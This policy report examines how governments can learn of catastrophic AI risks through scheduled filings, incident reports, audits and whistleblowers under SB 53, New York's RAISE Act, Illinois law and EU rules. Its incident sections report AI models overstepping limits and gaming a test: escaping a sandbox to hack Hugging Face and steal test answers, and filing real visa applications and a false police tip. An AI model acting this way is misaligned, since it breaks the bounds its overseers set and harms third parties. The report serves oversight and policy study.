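# How governments can learn of catastrophic risks at AI developers without relying on whistleblowers

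## Why do governments need more than whistleblowers?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines the term more precisely. Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

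A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI system, either because someone misuses it or because it acts outside human control. California's legislature defined a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also arise from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

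Most of the information a government would need to judge a catastrophic risk at an AI developer is inside the company. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, points to the same information asymmetry in aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the "evidence dilemma" lawmakers face, in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Better evidence would ease the dilemma, but the people who have it work for the developers.

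### Danger before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its public release and sometimes without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, starts from the premise that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why developers' internal use of AI models matters for safety. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request, including harmful ones. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's code, launching training runs or directing other AI systems. The work these models do is also consequential. The paper cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal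 code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

When a company releases a model publicly, users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. Internal use draws none of this scrutiny, so officials hear only what the company chooses to tell them. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so this report isn't required while the model stays in-house. The law separately requires developers to send the state periodic summaries of risks from internal use.

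A regulator that could choose what to learn from AI developers would start with test results, including the underlying results as well as the pass or fail, and whether the testers trust them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a model can tell when it is being evaluated, and its developer's scientists fear that later results will be worthless. The regulator would also want to know about safeguard failures, such as a model evading the monitoring meant to catch it, and about security breaches, above all the theft of model weights. These are the trained parameters that allow whoever holds them to run the model.

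The share of a company's research done by AI also matters, because better models can speed up the development of even better ones. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, one generation of AI makes a developer's research two to three times as fast and the next makes it ten times as fast, while national security officials treat the subject as a low priority.

Disagreements among staff are the information least likely to appear in an official filing. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance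 of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A regulator would want to know that the company's head of alignment science holds these views, ideally without having to learn it from social media.

### What has to go right

A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports misconduct or danger at an organisation to a person who can act on it. A government learns of an AI danger this way only if someone knows about it, thinks it serious enough to report, accepts the personal consequences and finds the right person to tell.

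Some of the best data on whistleblowing come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which examines cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Nobody can report a danger that nobody has noticed, and a danger may also go unreported if several people each know part of it but never share what they know.

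It is harder to judge how serious a problem is in AI than in a field like fraud. An accountant who finds fake invoices knows what they are, but a researcher who sees an alarming test result has to guess what it means for a model that does not exist yet. US law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that AI dangers may be difficult to prove to that standard because their nature and timing are so uncertain and experts disagree about them.

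Whistleblowing can also harm the people who do it. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), between 43% and 57% saw their careers suffer, and at least four received death threats. AI staff also have an unusual amount of money to lose. Most OpenAI employees work at will, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and could lose lucrative future payouts if they are dismissed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how employees may also censor themselves when everyone gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value.

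Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies, and that the firing had nothing to do with her objections. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether it was retaliation, which may discourage her former colleagues from raising concerns.

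Finding the right recipient can be just as hard. The worried employees in Wasil and colleagues' scenario do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. Transformer reported that OpenAI's internal channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. A government office can also receive more tips than it can handle. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and runs a well-regarded whistleblower programme, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite complaints that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips.

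Even when whistleblowing works, it is slow. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, long enough at the current pace of AI for several generations of models. The sample probably also makes whistleblowing look better than it is, because it leaves out people who stayed silent or whom nobody believed.

### The OpenAI exit agreements and the law since

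In the best-known AI case, which emerged in 2024, OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign unusually broad contracts. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the contracts barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, even on the basis of public facts, and anyone who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

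In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Besides objecting to the contracts, they argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report lawbreaking and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 fills part of that gap. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also may not use a contract to block such a disclosure. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If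 an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

The act protects only some employees and some disclosures. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers a danger has only the older right to report violations of law. The danger must also meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which has a closed list of causes. LawAI criticised a similar list in an earlier draft for leaving out dangers such as a model that offers extremely effective help with conventional explosives. The text in AGORA covers disclosures to officials and inside the company but not to the press, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems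 as Technology Grows* credits the act with protecting employees who speak publicly. The act therefore does not protect the public criticism that Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to make.

Whistleblower protection is uneven outside California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, while private companies build most of the models. Kwon and Casper (January 2026) found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, though general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois cover reports of some dangers even when no law is broken.

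Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in Congress in August 2026, would protect AI employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that it leaves out the staff of independent evaluation organisations, who test models before release and may see a developer misreport the results.

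### What only an insider can do

Governments still need whistleblowers, because managers who want to hide a danger can write a reassuring report, rehearse for an inspector and keep the worst files away from an auditor. An employee who has seen the real results can expose the deception. Beri and Baker credit the SEC's whistleblower programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The possibility of a tip also makes it riskier for managers to lie in reports, inspections or audits.

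Insiders can also move legislators. Days after Coxon resigned, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, and that the resignation was a large part of their motive. But this happened because one researcher chose to quit and write a long post, and no government can plan on that. Whistleblowing is a backstop, and it works better when governments have another way to learn of risks first.

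### Four situations and four channels

How well any source of information works depends on who at the company knows what, and on what they would do about it. The rest of the report tests each source against four situations:

- **Managers know of a danger and would report it.** They may lack only a deadline, a recipient or some assurance that honesty will not cost them. A whistleblower adds little here.
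- **Managers know of a danger and would conceal it**, perhaps to protect a launch or a lead over rivals. This is where whistleblowers matter most.
- **Staff hold a concern that managers have rejected.** Nobody need be lying, and the managers may be right. The company sees nothing to report and the employee may have no wrongdoing to expose, yet a regulator would want to hear the argument.
- **Nobody at the company has noticed the danger.** In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Candour is no help with a flaw that nobody has found. Somebody has to go looking.

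Apart from waiting for a whistleblower, a government has four main channels.

| Channel | Forms it takes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports | Scheduled reports, due at fixed times or before fixed events; incident reports, due after a harmful or dangerous event; reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not | Managers who know of the danger and tell the truth |
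| The government demands or looks | Demands for documents; government tests of models; resident inspectors, whose permanent workplace is the company's site; supervision, in which officials have broad rights to information and discretion over what to examine | Legal powers, and officials who know what to look for |
| Officials ask staff | Routine interviews, so that no employee has to come forward | Staff who know something and feel free to say it |
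| An outside auditor examines | Third-party audits; embedded assessments, which outsiders carry out inside the company with access close to that of its own staff | The auditor's access, skill and independence |

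## What must AI developers report on a regular schedule?

Scheduled reports, which developers must file even when nothing has gone wrong, let a government learn about a company's risks with little effort, because the company does most of the work of preparing them. California, New York and Illinois require them by law. The EU expects more detailed ones from companies that signed its code of practice, and China has a filing system with a different purpose. The US federal government had its own reporting rule for about 15 months, then dropped it.

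### California

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other changes to the model, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers also includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

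Both thresholds could miss a dangerous model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less of it. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations needs no release report under SB 53, however capable it is. A well-funded company that has no revenue because it isn't selling anything yet would not owe the state any summary of risks from internal use. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

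The risk filings cover only catastrophic risk, which the act defines by a minimum level of harm, so developers need not include a danger that threatens 40 lives. The definition also excludes information that people could find in a similar form without an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. It must describe how the company sets the capability thresholds that signal a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of making a material change.

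The act requires the developer to follow its own framework, which makes its voluntary commitments legally binding. But the act sets no minimum standard for those commitments, so a company can comply with this requirement even if its framework has high thresholds and weak safeguards.

A developer must issue a release report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers must give contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, which reveal little about danger. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model.

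The third filing is the only one meant to inform the state about risks from models the public can't use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summary is exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see it.

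It is unclear what the office does with these summaries. The act requires it to review incident reports, but not summaries of internal use. The act also lets the office share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. A warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach the state on time but be seen only by a few people in an emergency management agency.

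### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its framework and release report requirements are nearly identical to California's.

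The differences are mostly in the powers of the recipient, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must get the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies.

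Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years or when its contents materially change. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. It doesn't cover risk, but it lets the office know which companies it oversees and whom to call. The companies also pay the office's running costs.

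New York's most useful addition may be its rule-making power. The office can consider new reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so it could ask for better information without waiting for a new law. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over what the quarterly summaries contain.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same model, and developers file with the state's emergency management agency. They must provide the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, which should make companies' claims easier to compare. The disclosure statement is due every year from January 2027. The framework duty and the annual independent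 audit requirement start in January 2028.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

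Under that chapter, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. To justify the release, the report must explain why the company finds the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what would make its reasoning fail. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and samples of the model's answers in tests. Companies generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

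A Model Report that sets out the developer's argument is more useful to a regulator than a summary of results, because officials can check the argument for flaws instead of having to trust that a model stayed below a threshold. However, the AI Act generally does not count a model as being on the market while its developer uses it purely for internal processes, so the strongest models may run for months before a Model Report is due.

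China's rules cover a different set of risks. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The formal deadline is ten working days after the service starts, but regulators expect providers to complete the process before launch. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

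| Filing | Who files | When | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly; material changes within 30 days | Company website | Yes, with redactions |
| California: release report | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Before or at deployment | Company website | Yes, with redactions |
| California: internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No |
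| New York, from January 2027: framework and release report | As in California | As in California | Company website | Yes, with redactions |
| New York: internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| New York: disclosure statement | Large developers | Every two years, and after material changes | Same office | Only the list of filers |
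| Illinois: framework (from January 2028) and release report | As in California | As in California | Company website | Yes, with redactions |
| Illinois: internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Emergency management agency | No |
| Illinois: disclosure statement, from January 2027 | Large developers | Yearly, and after material changes | Emergency management agency | Only the list of filers |
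| EU: Model Report | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | By market release, with regular updates | AI Office | A summary at most |
| China: security assessment and algorithm filing | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Around launch | Cyberspace Administration | Only basic details of registered services |

### The federal order of 2023

For a time, the US government required companies to report their plans to train certain AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training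 plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare any covered training run they planned for the next six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

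The episode shows that a new president can end reporting required by executive order with a signature. The state laws are harder to repeal, but Congress could override them. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026.

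### Proposals to learn more, and sooner

None of the three state laws replaced the order's requirement that developers notify the government before training. Learning of a large training run months in advance gives officials time to find testers, ask about security and prepare for what the model might do. If they learn only at release, the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months. The EU has a partial version of this requirement, under which a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Any such notice reveals how big a model will be but little about what it will be able to do, because the developer doesn't know that yet.

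*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes differentiated disclosure, in which developers send different information to government, other developers and independent experts. For example, if a company finds a way to bypass its model's safeguards, other developers need enough information to check their own models and officials need to know how bad the consequences could be, but publishing the details would help attackers. The state laws divide information more crudely, with one set of documents for the public and another for a single office.

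ARI's August 2026 blueprint proposes the most extensive reporting on the automation of AI research. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the threshold is based on spending rather than revenue, it would cover a well-funded company with no product. Developers would send the federal government a confidential report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and a notice within four business days of discovering a material change. The timetable is modeled on the SEC's rules, which require listed companies to file quarterly accounts and to report major events between them.

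The reports would also be more specific than a "summary of any assessment". Developers would report the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous research, which an examiner could check against company records. Figures that are harder to check, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI replaced, would only supplement it. Developers would also report how much of the AI's output humans review, and whether the reviewers have enough time and information to judge it. A developer could not be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone.

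These numbers could mislead, because the share of computing power could stay flat while the AI gets much better at using it. The four-day notice also depends on what counts as a "material" change, which ARI leaves to later rules. The company would make that judgment first, and it would have commercial reasons to decide that a change wasn't material. Still, a regulator with a year of these quarterly figures would know far more about the pace of automated research than any state office can learn from the current summaries.

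California may move in the same direction. In November 2026 the state government recommended mandatory standards, independent testing at every stage of development and transparency into automated AI research, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the governor's office. A bill introduced on 7 December, which targets the five fastest-moving labs, would require monthly safety reports with independent verification, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

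### How much "trust but verify" verifies

The idea behind SB 53 is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Singer and colleagues explain in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. As evidence builds up, it should help lawmakers write better rules.

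*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is sensible, since a law that had prescribed particular safety tests in 2024 would probably be outdated by now.

The scheduled filings give the Office of Emergency Services no way to check what a company reports. The office receives the company's own summary of an assessment that the company designed, about a model that only the company can run. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) makes a related complaint, arguing that the act holds developers to their own commitments but that "mere transparency is insufficient". Singer and colleagues accept part of this. They call the act a first step and say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating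 models.

A scheduled filing works well when managers know of a danger and would report it, because it gives them a deadline and a recipient. If they would rather conceal the danger, they can write something reassuring in the filing instead. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the state would need another source, such as an employee or an auditor, to discover that a statement was false.

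A company can also keep bad news out of its reports without lying. If it must summarise "any assessment" but runs few assessments, it has little to report, and the regulator may not know which tests it decided not to run. None of the state laws requires a developer to record staff dissent in these filings, so a risk assessment that divided the safety team for weeks may reach the state with no mention of the disagreement.

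The filing duty may indirectly help uncover dangers that nobody at the company has noticed. The framework has to explain how the company assesses risks from internal use, so someone has to do those assessments and might find such dangers.

There is little evidence so far about how good the filings are. California's legislature found in 2025 that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient across developers. Google, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. SB 53 should end such delays, and anyone can check whether it has, because release reports are public.

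Nobody outside the state government can do the same for the quarterly summaries. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on safety incidents, but the act does not require the report to cover the summaries, even in anonymised form. New York's office will have more freedom, since its annual report must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The first report is due in January 2028.

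## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Incident reports describe what a model did, unlike scheduled reports, which mostly contain a company's own assessment of what its models might do. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own requirements.

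These laws had their first real test in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly got into computers they had no permission to use. In most of these cases, it is doubtful that any law required the developer to tell a government.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The text of the act, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

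- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

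The first three categories all require actual harm. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of the world's most capable model, this act would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone got hurt. This was deliberate, since an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature lists an amendment that cut some categories back to incidents that "actually result in harm".

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, although *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes it as covering any accident that poses such a risk. If an escaped model is about to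 hurt people but hasn't yet, the rule applies only if the escape fits the fourth category of incident.

The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may, but need not, amend the report if it learns more. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, which the state's cybersecurity centre runs, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

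New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, even if they aren't certain. The policy tracker MultiState notes that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which opened its online portal in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the public will not be able to get these reports through the state's records law. California's incident reports are exempt from its records law too.

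The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same four pieces of information as California's law. Illinois, like New York, has a 72-hour deadline. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadlines don't cover any events that California's law leaves out.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". They must also report possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

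The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, warns that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. "Serious harm to property" could presumably be far less than California's $1 billion. But the European definition also applies only after harm has occurred, and it has no category for a model that deceives its developer.

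The Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the companies that signed its safety chapter. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company can therefore send a first report with few details and give officials more information later.

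| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
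| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours | State emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm | Same as the AI Act |

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected a significant breach of its systems and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

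According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could attack computer systems. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

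So the victim was the first to tell the public. When an incident affects outsiders, managers who want to hide it have to worry that somebody else may notice and talk. If the agents had escaped the sandbox but stayed within OpenAI's own network, nobody outside the company could have noticed.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their view is understandable given the definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each part of that category.

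The first element is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The next element excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour. This exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill in a controlled setting and seems not to have planned for an attack on a real company. The last element, a demonstration of "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

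One could disagree with them on that last point, because a model that finds an unknown flaw, escapes and attacks a third party without instructions has shown several of the abilities that a catastrophic loss of control would require. Reasonable people inside OpenAI might have disagreed about it too. The act leaves the first decision to the company, so managers who think an event doesn't qualify can overrule a safety researcher who thinks it does, and the state will then never hear about it.

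Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the law makes a developer's duty to report depend on facts that often take an investigation to establish, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to greater danger. The report is supposed to come first, to give officials the information they need to start an investigation.

California might have learned very little even from a compulsory report. The four required items don't cover how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the models lacked their usual safety training, how long the breach lasted before OpenAI noticed, or whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. Arnold and Llerena list all of these among the questions still open in July.

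OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. The state eventually sought the facts through its attorney general, who opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

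#### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach as well as the public. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the act did require a report in this case but may not in future ones. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful. They argue that the definition of a serious incident may not cover the breach, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. The Code of Practice also lists such breaches, but it binds only the companies that choose to follow it and can't change the act.

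The AI Act also generally excludes models used purely internally. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and if that model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report the breach would probably have been weaker.

Despite the uncertainty, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident, Fischer and Presta write. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office is also investigating Anthropic, whose agents hacked other organisations, and that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. An early notice was useful to the EU, even though it was incomplete and perhaps voluntary, because officials knew whom to question.

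Governments can't count on developers to report incidents. OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, according to a European Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. A developer can use that ambiguity to avoid filing.

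### Twenty visa applications

In the second case, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and in October disclosed it publicly along with several other unintended actions by its models.

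This incident doesn't seem to meet any of the state definitions. Nobody was injured, the model doesn't appear to have deceived Anthropic, and 20 half-finished visa forms do not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. It is hard to call it a serious incident under the EU's definition either. A regulator would still want to know about the underlying failure, even if a law about catastrophic risk perhaps shouldn't cover visa forms. The model was told to work in a practice environment, but when it met an obstacle, it acted on a real government system instead. With a more dangerous task, the same failure could do a great deal of damage.

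Reporting deadlines don't shorten the time a developer takes to detect an incident, as another of Anthropic's disclosures shows. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and the department heard about it in early October, Hoefer writes. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report an incident than one with good monitoring, and the deadline never starts if the developer doesn't discover it.

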